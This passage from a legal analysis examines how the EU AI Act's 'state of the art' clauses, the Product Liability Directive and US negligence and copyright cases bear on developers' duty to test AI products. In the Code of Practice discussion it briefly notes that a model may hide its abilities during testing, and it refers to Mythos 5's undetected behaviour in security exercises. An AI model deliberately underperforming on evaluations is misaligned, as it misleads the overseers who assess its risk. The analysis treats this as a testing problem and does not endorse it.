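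A company's size is not a reliable guide to which precautions it can take, however. In METR's comparison, the policy of Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, included seven of the nine elements, while NVIDIA's included five. Some precautions cost a small company little, and its customers need protection as much as anyone else's. A court should therefore ask what the particular precaution would have cost the company and what it would have achieved, rather than excuse small companies in general.

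Another objection is that these rules burden the most careful company, which has to use its own safety tools while its competitors do not. For a tool the company already has, the burden may be small, and finding errors before they hurt anyone also saves the company money. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the one company that supplied radios did not have to pay, and its good practice counted against a less careful competitor. A careful developer faces more legal risk when it uses a tool on only some of its products, as the doctors in *Helling* gave their eye test to only some patients. It should record how it chose what to test so that it can defend the choice.

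Closed developers, which run their models on their own computers, can block dangerous requests and monitor what users do. Open-weight developers let anyone download their models, and after that they can't take a model back or force users to keep its safeguards. If courts required every developer to monitor use as the leading closed developers do, releasing a powerful open-weight model would nearly always be negligent, even if openness did more good than harm. A court applying the Hand formula would have to count the good that openness does.

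But open-weight developers that are behind the leaders have an advantage in testing before release. A more capable model may already be on sale that they can use to test their own, and they can learn from what went wrong when closed models with similar abilities came out. An open-weight developer that repeats a competitor's well-publicised mistake will struggle to claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

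## "State of the art" in EU law

EU legislation requires in advance the kind of comparison between a company and its industry that American and English courts make case by case. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires several kinds of company to match the "state of the art". EU product liability law excuses a manufacturer if the state of scientific and technical knowledge was too limited to reveal a defect. Despite the similar wording, the AI Act mostly refers to accepted good practice, while product liability law refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere.

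### Three clauses of the AI Act

The clauses below all bind "providers", meaning those who develop an AI system or model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. A provider does not have to be based in the EU.

| Clause | Who must comply | What must match the state of the art | Qualifying words | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8(1) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | How they meet the requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy | "Generally acknowledged" | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
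| Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Methods of marking the output and detecting the marks | "Generally acknowledged" and "technically feasible" | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Article 55(1)(a) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Protocols and tools for evaluating the model | "Standardised", but neither of the phrases above | 2 August 2025 |

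Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing between job applicants, and others because they belong to products that EU safety law already regulates. The hospital's dosing program would probably be in the second group, since EU law treats software that guides treatment as a medical device and usually requires an independent body to assess it. According to the European Commission's *Article 8* page, the provider must meet the Act's requirements "taking into account" the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art on AI". Whether the program's testing was good enough therefore depends partly on the state of the art. The article does not separately require a company to use the best tools it owns.

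In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2028 instead of August 2027 to regulated products such as medical devices. According to the preamble, the dates moved because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. The wording of Article 8(1) stayed the same, as the consolidated text in *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* shows.

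Two other provisions could delay or weaken the effect on the hospital's program. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly, so a program first sold in 2027 could stay outside Article 8 for years. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where sectoral rules, such as those on medical devices, can apply in place of the Act's requirements because they protect people at least as well.

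Article 50(2) addresses deception by requiring providers to mark AI output so that software can recognise it, and to make a means of detection available. The 2026 amendments gave providers of systems already on the market four extra months to comply, which ended on 2 December.

Article 55(1)(a) is the most important of the three for developers of the most capable models. It requires them to evaluate a model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*) and to test it by trying to make it misbehave. The obligation applies only to models with systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the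 experts who chaired the drafting of the related code of practice assumed that only about 5–15 companies would be subject to these obligations.

Here EU law imposes more obligations on a company because its model is more capable, but these obligations depend on how dangerous the model is and how it compares with the most advanced models of the day. Having a model that would be unusually good at testing medical software does not trigger them.

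The phrase also appears in the preamble to a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider whose system is not meant for this purpose, but could foreseeably be used for it, needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider that copied the best safeguards in the industry could therefore still break the law if those safeguards did not work on its own system.

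### Accepted practice and objective feasibility

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which concern Article 50, give the fullest official explanation of the phrase. They define the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience and is "accepted as good practice in technology". It doesn't necessarily include the latest research if that is still experimental.

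The guidelines treat technical feasibility as objective, so it does not depend on one provider's resources and capabilities. A company cannot claim that an established watermark is infeasible just because its small engineering team does not know how to install it. A provider also does not have to use a solution that is "not yet developed or available on the market". If a developer has invented a watermark that survives heavy editing but has neither published nor sold it, Article 50(2) probably does not require anyone, including that developer, to use it.

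The Commission also accepts that some marking methods may cost too much for the little they add. Its example is a car's navigation system, where simpler marks may be enough because the output stays inside the car and is unlikely to deceive anybody. This resembles the weighing of burden and benefit in the Hand formula, but the guidelines apply it to narrow categories of product, regardless of what a precaution would cost each company.

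The guidelines do not bind courts, and they interpret only Article 50. But the Commission took its definition from its request that the European standards bodies write standards for high-risk systems, and Article 8(1) uses the same words, "generally acknowledged". The Commission is therefore unlikely to read them differently there. On that reading, the developer of the hospital's program could comply with Article 8(1) without using its unreleased model if its testing matched good practice elsewhere.

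Article 8(1) is close to a rule of custom, because an authority applying it has to ask what practice is generally acknowledged as good, whereas an American court can find a whole industry negligent. The authority could still look beyond AI companies, for instance to hospitals or academic researchers, and it could rely on the Act's separate requirements for accuracy and risk management. The Commission also expects providers to adapt their marking methods as the state of the art develops, so a method that complies in 2026 may not be enough in 2028.

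### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not define its version of the phrase. The main guidance is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025, but a company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and demonstrate compliance in some other way.

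The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. This definition is much more demanding than the one in the Commission's Article 50 guidelines. METR (2025) reads the opening commitment, to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, as requiring companies to exceed best practices. Companies that train frontier models may therefore fall short even if they do what their competitors do.

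Signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", except where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. For example, if a small model fails even simple tests of biological knowledge, its developer might not need an expensive study of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The word "conclusively" makes the exception narrow, because many safety tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but few can prove that it doesn't.

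The phrase affects how developers must test their models. A test may understate what a model can do if the testers write poor instructions or give it too little computing time, or if the model hides its abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art, and to put in enough effort to match what potential misusers could achieve. Testers may need to give the model tools, extra training or more computing time. If criminals could attach a model to hacking software, testing how it answers questions without that software would not be enough.

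A signatory that already uses state-of-the-art methods may still have to go beyond them or hold its model back. It must decide in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept. If its assessment finds more risk than that, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may proceed only once the risk is acceptable. If no known safeguard can reduce a model's danger, a claimant in negligence would struggle to name a precaution the company should have taken, but a signatory has already promised not to proceed. This commitment is weakened by letting each company set its own threshold, although the company must justify the threshold to the Commission.

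The Code also *encourages* signatories to advance the state of the art, for instance by finding ways to block help with biological weapons without blocking ordinary biomedical research. A company may use more efficient methods if they achieve equal or better safety. The preamble says such methods should be considered for wider adoption, and mentions sharing evaluation methods as a way to save effort. It does not oblige a company to give its best methods to competitors.

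The Code applies lighter rules to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant tests of dangerous abilities. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause systemic harm, and know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would be expected to increase the risk. The company can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that the company may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model reports.

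This makes the burden depend on the *increase* in risk. If two companies release equally dangerous models, the one with an earlier model to compare against could face less work. That is reasonable if the earlier model was assessed properly, but if the assessment missed something, the lighter process could repeat the mistake for every later model that looks no worse. Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's security exercises shows how this might happen, since nobody had tried the test that would have exposed it.

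Signing the Code gives a company less legal protection than it might hope. The Code's opening states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the preamble to the 2026 amendments confirms that codes of this kind do not create a presumption of conformity. Nevertheless, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape the minimum standard of practice expected of frontier developers worldwide. An American claimant could offer the chapter as evidence of custom.

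### A method known inside one company

Articles 8(1) and 50(2) refer to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which almost certainly excludes a secret method, because nobody outside the company has been able to acknowledge it. Article 55(1)(a) is harder to interpret because it omits those words. The Code also refers to the forefront of research, which may well be inside a company, since much of the most advanced work on testing AI models takes place in the laboratories that build them. In addition, the Code calls for an interpretation that serves its purpose of reducing systemic risk, and it would be odd to let a company test a dangerous model with a published method that its own staff had replaced a year earlier.

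But Article 55 also requires "standardised" protocols and tools, and a method that one team uses in private is not standardised in any ordinary sense. If secret methods did belong to the state of the art, every other provider would in theory have to match methods it had never heard of. An authority could avoid that result by expecting only the method's owner to use it, but that test would no longer be the state of the art and would be closer to the superior-knowledge rule in negligence.

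Article 55 is most safely read as not directly requiring a company to use its secret methods, though the Code may sometimes have that effect. A signatory has to gather relevant information about its model and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If its researchers use a secret technique and discover that the model can sabotage a power grid, the company cannot leave the discovery out of the assessment just because the technique is unpublished. It is less clear whether a company that has such a technique may choose not to run it. The Code's commitment to use "at least" state-of-the-art methods of drawing out a model's abilities gives the Commission an argument against that choice, though no court has considered it.

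The 2026 amendments make a company's private knowledge relevant in one other situation. If a business turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to calculate doses, the original provider must tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. These obligations concern what the original provider knows, even if nobody else knows it. The original provider can avoid them by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

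An unreleased model is mostly outside the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended text still excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The Code's signatories, however, promise to assess systemic risk during development as well. The exclusion may matter for the investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that the Commission is reportedly planning. It does not help the maker of the dosing program, because the program is on sale and its provider must answer for how it was tested.

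### What the Commission can do to a developer

The obligations in Article 55 began in August 2025. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the article on fines did not apply until 2 August 2026, so for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking those obligations. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

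The Commission, acting through its AI Office, now has sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, or if it suspects systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then tell the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

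When the Commission uses its power to evaluate models, it may learn from a company's documents that the company has kept a better test secret, and could ask why the company did not use it. It could also encourage the company to publish the test, or account for the advance in later guidance without revealing trade secrets. Other companies would then find it harder to treat the older method as the forefront of the field.

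The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office the supervisor of many AI *systems* whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, it can inspect premises, question staff and order a company to preserve documents. Companies that refuse to cooperate face periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they refuse, or about €2.7 million a day for the company with €20 billion in annual turnover. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding.

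National authorities would still oversee the hospital's dosing program even if the same company had built its underlying model, because the amendments exclude regulated products such as medical devices. They will also do most of the enforcement of Article 50, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Injured people do not receive any of the money from these fines.

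### The new Product Liability Directive

The hospital patient would seek compensation under Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. EU countries must write the new rules into national law by the same date. England, which is outside the EU, keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

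The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside the course of business. A person who suffers physical or medically recognised psychological injury can claim without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

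The hospital's dosing program would almost certainly be defective, and a claimant could prove that without pointing to the developer's newer and better model. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one has come onto the market. A company has to pay for injuries from products that were not safe enough, but not for every injury that its latest model would have avoided.

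The AI Act can help the patient prove a defect. If the program did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court must presume that it was defective, unless the developer proves otherwise. The patient can also ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the same presumption applies. Compliance with the Act does not prove that the program was safe.

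The developer can avoid liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anybody to discover the defect. Lawyers often call this the development risk defence. The directive's preamble refers to the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible, not to what the company knew. Countries may exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

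This test comes from *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), a 1997 judgment of the European Court of Justice. The British statute gave a manufacturer a defence if a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission argued that this brought negligence back into a strict liability law by comparing the manufacturer with its competitors. The Court dismissed the case because British judges could interpret the statute consistently with the directive, and the Commission had cited no judgment in which they had not done so.

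The Court explained that the defence depends on the state of scientific and technical knowledge, including its most advanced level, rather than on the practices and safety standards of the manufacturer's industry. The law presumes that the manufacturer was informed of that knowledge, but the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, contrasted an American researcher's article in an international English-language journal with a similar study in a local Chinese-language journal that did not circulate outside Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find.

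Tesauro also thought a single researcher's finding could defeat the defence, even if most experts disagreed. Under the Article 50 guidelines, by contrast, one new and untested finding would not yet be state of the art.

English judges have applied the defence strictly. *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) concerned patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the infection but for several years had no test to identify it. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect it in a particular bag. If courts in the EU follow the same reasoning, a developer whose model was known to invent facts sometimes could not rely on the defence by showing that nobody could have predicted a particular false answer. The defence would cover only kinds of defect that nobody had yet recognised.

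More capable models on general sale are likely to narrow the defence further. Once Calif had found the PHP flaw with a model that anyone could buy, the maker of a commercial product with a similar flaw could not easily have argued in court that the flaw was undiscoverable. The test is whether the knowledge of the time made it possible to find the defect, not whether a reasonable company would have looked for it.

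Software makers also face a later cut-off date than the one in the 1985 directive. The manufacturer has to show that the defect could not have been discovered at any point while it controlled the product, and a company that can still send updates remains in control. The maker of a program sold in 2027 may therefore lose this defence because of a discovery in 2029.

### One secret technique under both laws

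Suppose two companies start selling dosing programs in January 2029, after Article 8 has begun to apply to medical products. Both programs rely on the same faulty drug database and double the dose for patients who take one rare combination of four drugs. No published method would reveal the error, and nobody has recognised that databases can fail in this way. Researchers at the first company have a secret technique that would find the error, but they have never run it on the program. Each program injures a patient in March.

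Neither company has broken Article 8(1) by failing to use the technique, because it is not generally acknowledged. Under the directive, both programs are defective, so each company has to pay unless it can prove that the defect was undiscoverable. The second company probably can, because nobody outside the first company had access to the technique.

The first company would rely on the preamble, under which courts consider objective knowledge rather than what a particular company knew. It could also cite the blood case, in which Burton suggested that unpublished research inside one company's laboratory might be inaccessible. The patient would reply that the technique was accessible to the company that invented it. The Court of Justice made the test objective so that manufacturers could not use their own ignorance as a defence, and there is little reason to let a manufacturer escape liability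 under the same test because it kept its knowledge secret. The patient's argument seems better, but the Court has not ruled on it.

Now suppose the researchers publish their technique in June, and more patients are injured in December. Both companies could still have updated their programs.

| Status of the technique | Does Article 8(1) call for its use? | First company's defence under the directive | Second company's defence under the directive |
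|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | No | Probably fails | Probably succeeds |
| Published but not yet accepted practice | Probably not | Fails | Fails |
| Accepted good practice | Yes, if suited to the program | Fails | Fails |

The first company may have to compensate its patient for the March injuries even if it complied with the AI Act, because of what its researchers knew how to do, while the second company owes nothing for an identical program. As in *Baker*, the company that did more research is worse off. Both companies would have to pay for the December injuries, even if the technique took another two years to become accepted practice under the Act.

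In the original hospital case, the developer could not use the defence, because anyone could have discovered the flaw by entering a patient with the uncommon kidney condition and comparing the suggested dose with a textbook.

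## Cases in which the ability to detect led to a duty

The hospital patient's lawyers would argue that the developer should have looked for the flaw because it could have found it. American courts have heard much the same argument against pharmacies, file-sharing services and online marketplaces whose computers could detect some danger to other people. Some of these companies had promised to look for the danger and others had already found it, and courts have been willing to base a duty on either fact. They have been much more reluctant to do so when the company was merely able to look.

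### A pharmacy that advertised its software

Robert Baker took Parnate, an antidepressant that can cause severe complications when combined with certain other drugs. In February 1992 a doctor prescribed him a decongestant for a cold, and he took the prescription to the branch of Arbor Drugs that had filled his Parnate prescription 11 days earlier. The pharmacy's computer system, Arbortech Plus, detected the interaction and printed the letter "I" on the label. The pharmacist knew that nobody should take the two drugs together, but she never saw the warning on the screen, probably because a technician had overridden it. Baker had a stroke that evening. In July he killed himself, writing in a note that the stroke was too much for him.

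In *Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc* (1996), the Michigan Court of Appeals held that a pharmacy had assumed a duty to use its drug-interaction software with due care, because it had used the software and told the public that it would catch harmful interactions. One commercial said that a prescription there was "not just filled quickly, it's filled safely". The trial judge had dismissed the claim, ruling that the pharmacy owed Baker no duty. Michigan courts had previously held that pharmacists need not monitor their customers' use of drugs, or warn of side effects if a prescription looks proper, but had left open what a pharmacist must do about two incompatible prescriptions.

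When a company takes on a protective task that it had no obligation to perform, which lawyers call a voluntary undertaking, the law requires it to perform the task carefully. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older version of the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, sets out the usual conditions for liability. A careless company can be liable for physical harm only if its carelessness increased the risk of that harm, if it had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victim, or if the harm happened because somebody relied on it.

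Arbor Drugs had to use its software carefully, but it did not have to guarantee that the software would catch everything. The decision did not require other pharmacies to buy such software. It is not certain that the advertising was decisive, since the computer had caught the danger and the pharmacy sold the drug anyway. But the judges mentioned both the use of the software and the advertising, so a company that runs a detector without telling anyone can still argue that it has not taken on a duty.

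The court also revived claims for fraud and for breach of Michigan's consumer protection law because of the advertising. A supervisor had testified that Arbortech Plus was new, unfinished and still in testing when Baker bought his medicines. The court thought a jury could find that the company had made its advertising claims recklessly. An AI developer that overstates what its monitoring can do could face similar liability, even if it owes no one a duty of care.

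Nine years later, the same court ruled against Theresa Saukas, whose pharmacy had sold her, six months apart, two drugs that together can increase the risk of a dangerous rash. Murphy (2005), dissenting in *Saukas v. Walker Street Pharmacy, Inc*, would have imposed a duty "regardless of whether a duty was voluntarily assumed", partly because any pharmacy has, or can easily acquire, the means to monitor what it sells to each customer. This is very close to the argument that there is a duty to detect when detection is easy. The other two judges did not accept it, and the Michigan Supreme Court, in *Saukas v. Walker Street Pharmacy, Inc* (2006), declined to review the case.

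The duty a company takes on depends on what its customers could reasonably understand it to have undertaken. *Two high courts uphold pharmacists' duty to warn* (Drug Topics, 2002) describes *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), in which a pharmacy gave a man a short list of a drug's side effects that left out the one that permanently injured him. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a patient could read such a list as complete, and that the pharmacy's duty matched "what it appeared to have undertaken". A single label telling the patient to take the drug with food would not have given that impression. David Brushwood, a pharmacist and lawyer, advised pharmacies to print on their handouts that the list was incomplete.

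### An allergy already in the computer

The computer at a Wal-Mart pharmacy in McHenry, Illinois, had a record that Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin, ibuprofen and acetaminophen. Staff had asked about her allergies on each of about six earlier visits. In August 1993 her doctor phoned in a prescription for Toradol, a painkiller that people allergic to aspirin should not take. Her husband listed the allergies again when he went to pick it up. The pharmacy supplied the drug without any warning, although its manager later testified that the pharmacist would have had to override an alert to do so. Within 40 minutes of the first dose, Happel had trouble breathing, and she went into anaphylactic shock.

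In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy must warn either the doctor or the patient when it knows both the patient's allergies and that the prescribed drug is wrong for people who have them. Wal-Mart had argued that warning patients was the doctor's job. American courts often accept that argument from drug makers and pharmacists, because a doctor knows the patient's history and they do not. The court rejected it here because the pharmacy had the patient's allergies on record and knew the drug was unsuitable. A warning would have taken one telephone call, and a pharmacist there testified that she already made such calls once or twice a month.

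Wal-Mart also predicted that pharmacies would protect themselves by no longer asking about allergies. The court did not really deny this. It said that customers who answer such questions expect the pharmacy to use the answers, and that a pharmacy could not collect the information and then ignore it. It thought the benefits of the duty far outweighed any bad effects. But the court said the duty would not require anyone to monitor patients' drug use, so a pharmacy that never asked about allergies would fall outside the ruling.

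Later courts have mostly agreed on this. According to the National Law Review's *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn*, an Illinois appeal court refused to extend *Happel* to a patient whose doctor had prescribed a drug for too long, because *Happel* concerned actual knowledge of the allergy, the conflict and the likely injury. The Utah Supreme Court followed *Happel* in *Jensen v. Walgreen Co* (2025). Steven Jensen had taken oxycodone for years when his doctor added clonazepam, a combination that can stop breathing. The pharmacist overrode an on-screen warning without calling the doctor, and Jensen died within 36 hours. The court held that the pharmacist still owed him ordinary care, but his family would have to prove the rest of their case, and the doctor had testified that he would have told the pharmacist to go ahead.

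In *Jensen*, the warning on the screen was part of the evidence that the pharmacist knew of the risk. If an AI developer's staff read an alert and dismissed it, the alert would probably be evidence of the developer's knowledge too. It is less clear how a court would treat an alert that no one opened. The facts in *Arbor Drugs* came close to that, since the pharmacist never saw the warning, but the judges relied on the company's undertaking, so they did not have to decide whether the company knew of the risk because of the warning in its computer.

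*Happel* gives the injured patient little help, because the dosing program's developer never ran its unreleased model on the program and so had no alert to ignore. The case would help a good deal if the developer had run the model and it had flagged the kidney patients.

### Napster's power to search its own index

Copyright law contains the strongest judicial statements that a company must use its ability to detect infringement. Napster ran a central index of the music files on its users' computers, which let them find and copy each other's songs. Record companies sued Napster for its users' infringement, in part on the ground that it was vicariously liable. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it.

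In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the record companies would probably win their copyright claims against Napster. Napster's terms allowed it to exclude any user for any reason, and free music attracted the users on whom its future revenue depended. The court said that a company with the right to exclude users must exercise it "to its fullest extent", and that "turning a blind eye to detectable acts of infringement" for profit leads to liability.

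The court then limited the obligation to what Napster's system allowed. Napster could search the file names in its index but could not read the files, so it had to police only the index. The record companies also had to tell Napster which works they owned and which files contained them before Napster had to block anything.

Blocking by file name worked badly because users could misspell a singer's name. Napster installed a new filter that recognised the sound of a recording, and the trial judge ordered Napster to keep file transfers switched off until the filter worked well enough. Napster objected that its duty extended only to the system it had at the time of the first appeal. Judge Beezer (2002), in a second *A&M Records v. Napster*, disagreed, because the new filter still searched files listed on Napster's index and Napster had to do "everything feasible" to block the works that the owners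 had identified.

Napster's obligation grew with detection technology more directly than any other in the cases here. When a better filter became available, the court required Napster to use it. But Napster had chosen and installed the filter itself and was already under an injunction, and copyright owners still had to say which music it should look for. The judges did not order Napster to invent a filter or to search for music that nobody had complained about.

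### Companies that did not filter

Grokster and StreamCast, which tried to win over Napster's former users, distributed file-sharing software that worked without a central index, so they had much less ability to see what people copied. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, and found ample evidence of that aim in the two companies' advertising and internal messages. Neither company had tried to develop a filter, which the Court treated as further evidence of intent. A footnote adds that, without other evidence of intent, a court could not hold a company contributorily liable just because it failed to prevent infringement, if its product had substantial lawful uses.

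eBay knew in general that sellers on its site were offering counterfeit jewellery under the Tiffany brand. It took down listings when Tiffany reported them but refused to search for suspicious listings and remove them before they appeared. The judge in *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. et al v. eBay Inc* (2008), in the Southern District of New York, held that trademark law did not require eBay to do so. According to Stanford CIS (2008), he also found that eBay had not been wilfully blind, because it had invested heavily in technology against counterfeits. So eBay's ability to detect counterfeits helped its defence, as evidence of good faith.

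In *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc* (2010), the Second Circuit upheld the trademark ruling for eBay but sent back a claim about eBay's advertising. Kasdan (2010) explains in *The 2nd Circuit Stance on Tiffany v. eBay* that eBay was responsible for its own words about the Tiffany goods on its site, and that its general knowledge of counterfeits was relevant to whether those words misled people. The trial judge later decided the advertising claim for eBay too.

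The U.S. Supreme Court later weakened part of *Napster* in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Over about two years, a firm working for music companies sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices of infringement by its subscribers. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Court unanimously reversed the ruling against Cox, and seven of the nine justices held that a company is contributorily liable only if it intends people to use its service to infringe. Knowing about infringement and failing to act does not establish that intent, which requires the company to have encouraged infringement or sold a service with no other substantial use.

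According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the decision apparently ends the older test of knowledge plus material contribution, which the Ninth Circuit had applied to Napster. Vicarious liability was not before the Court, so the passage about detectable infringement survives for now. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, expects that it will be harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement. The decision matters less for physical injuries, because the justices were unwilling to extend liability beyond what Congress had written into the Copyright Act, whereas state judges made the law of negligence and continue to develop it.

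### What legislatures chose

In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge held that Prodigy, an early online service, was a publisher, and so responsible for its users' libels, because it moderated their messages. An anonymous user had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy had presented itself as a family service, appointed people to enforce its guidelines and used software to screen messages for offensive words. The judge counted the software against Prodigy, even though it could not have recognised a libel. Four years earlier, Prodigy's competitor CompuServe, which did not review what it carried, had escaped liability in a similar case.

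Congress reversed the result in 1996. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else supplied, and protects a service that removes offensive material in good faith. A service can now screen content without becoming liable for everything it misses, or choose not to screen at all. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the protection applies even after the victim tells the service about the libel.

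In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman complained about fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted, and a Yahoo executive told her that the company would deal with them, but it did not. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block her claim that Yahoo had broken a promise on which she relied, though it did block her claim that Yahoo had carelessly handled a task it had taken on, because removing profiles is something publishers do.

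Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, which is why the record companies could sue Napster. Section 230 would not help the developer of the dosing program, because the program itself supplied the wrong dose. A developer that wants protection for text its model wrote has to argue that the information came from someone else.

Congress made a different choice about child sexual abuse material. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, an online service that gains actual knowledge of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Since 2024, the largest services have risked fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. But the statute does not require a service to monitor its users or search for the material. A service that scans every upload may therefore have to make thousands of reports that it would not have to make if it never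 scanned.

A constitutional reason not to force companies to search is that courts might then treat them as government agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. When courts have admitted such evidence, they have relied on the fact that the companies scanned voluntarily.

The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 barred member states from imposing a general obligation on online services to monitor what users store or send, and the Digital Services Act of 2022 keeps the ban. Under the 2022 act, a service also does not lose its protection from liability merely because it investigates illegal content voluntarily and in good faith.

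The ban allows targeted searches. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), a Facebook user had called an Austrian politician a "corrupt oaf", among other things, and an Austrian court found the post unlawful. The European Court of Justice held that a national court may order Facebook to remove identical posts, whoever wrote them. The order may also cover posts with essentially the same message, if it describes them precisely enough that Facebook does not have to make its own assessment. The Court noted that Facebook could use automated tools for this.

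A current model could recognise far more rewordings of an insult than the tools available in 2019. That does not clearly widen what a court may order, because the Court wanted to spare the service from judging what was unlawful, and the service would still be making that judgment if it used a model to do so.

These limits exist largely to protect users' privacy and speech, so they are good reasons to hesitate before requiring a developer to read every conversation with its chatbot. But they give almost no reason to avoid requiring the developer to test a dosing program on invented patients, since those tests involve nobody's messages.

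### A duty that rests on ability alone

The American cases involved different combinations of ability, knowledge and promises:

| Case | Could the company detect the danger? | Had it detected the particular danger? | Had it promised to? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arbor Drugs* | Yes | Yes, by computer | Yes, in commercials | Duty to use the software carefully |
| *Happel* | Yes | Yes | Not decided | Duty to warn |
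| *Napster* | Yes, from file names | Yes, for files the owners identified | No | Must search its index for works the owners name |
| *Grokster* | Barely | Not in particular cases | No | Lack of a filter is evidence of intent, but not enough alone |
| *Tiffany* | In part | Only after reports | Disputed advertising | No duty to search in advance |
| *Cox* | Through the owners' notices | Yes, by account | No | No contributory liability without intent |

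None of these courts imposed a duty to look simply because the company was able to. *Napster* comes closest, but there the company also controlled access to the index, profited from the infringement and received notice of what to search for. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers has similar control, since it can close accounts and search conversations, and it earns money from subscriptions. A claimant could cite *Napster*, but only by analogy, because negligence law does not ordinarily make a company answer for its customers' wrongs just because it could have supervised them.

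This is a serious obstacle for someone injured by a criminal who used a general-purpose model. The developer's ability to screen requests would not be enough to establish a duty. The developer's knowledge of a particular user's plans would be much better evidence, as in the lawsuits over chatbot conversations that draw on *Tarasoff*, the California case about a therapist's dangerous patient.

The hospital patient does not have this difficulty, because the developer owed patients reasonable care from the start. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* also already had to take care of the barges, and the availability of radios affected only what that care involved. The patient can therefore use the developer's ability to detect the flaw as evidence of breach without asking a court to create a new duty, which makes *Tiffany* and *Cox* weak authorities against the patient's claim.

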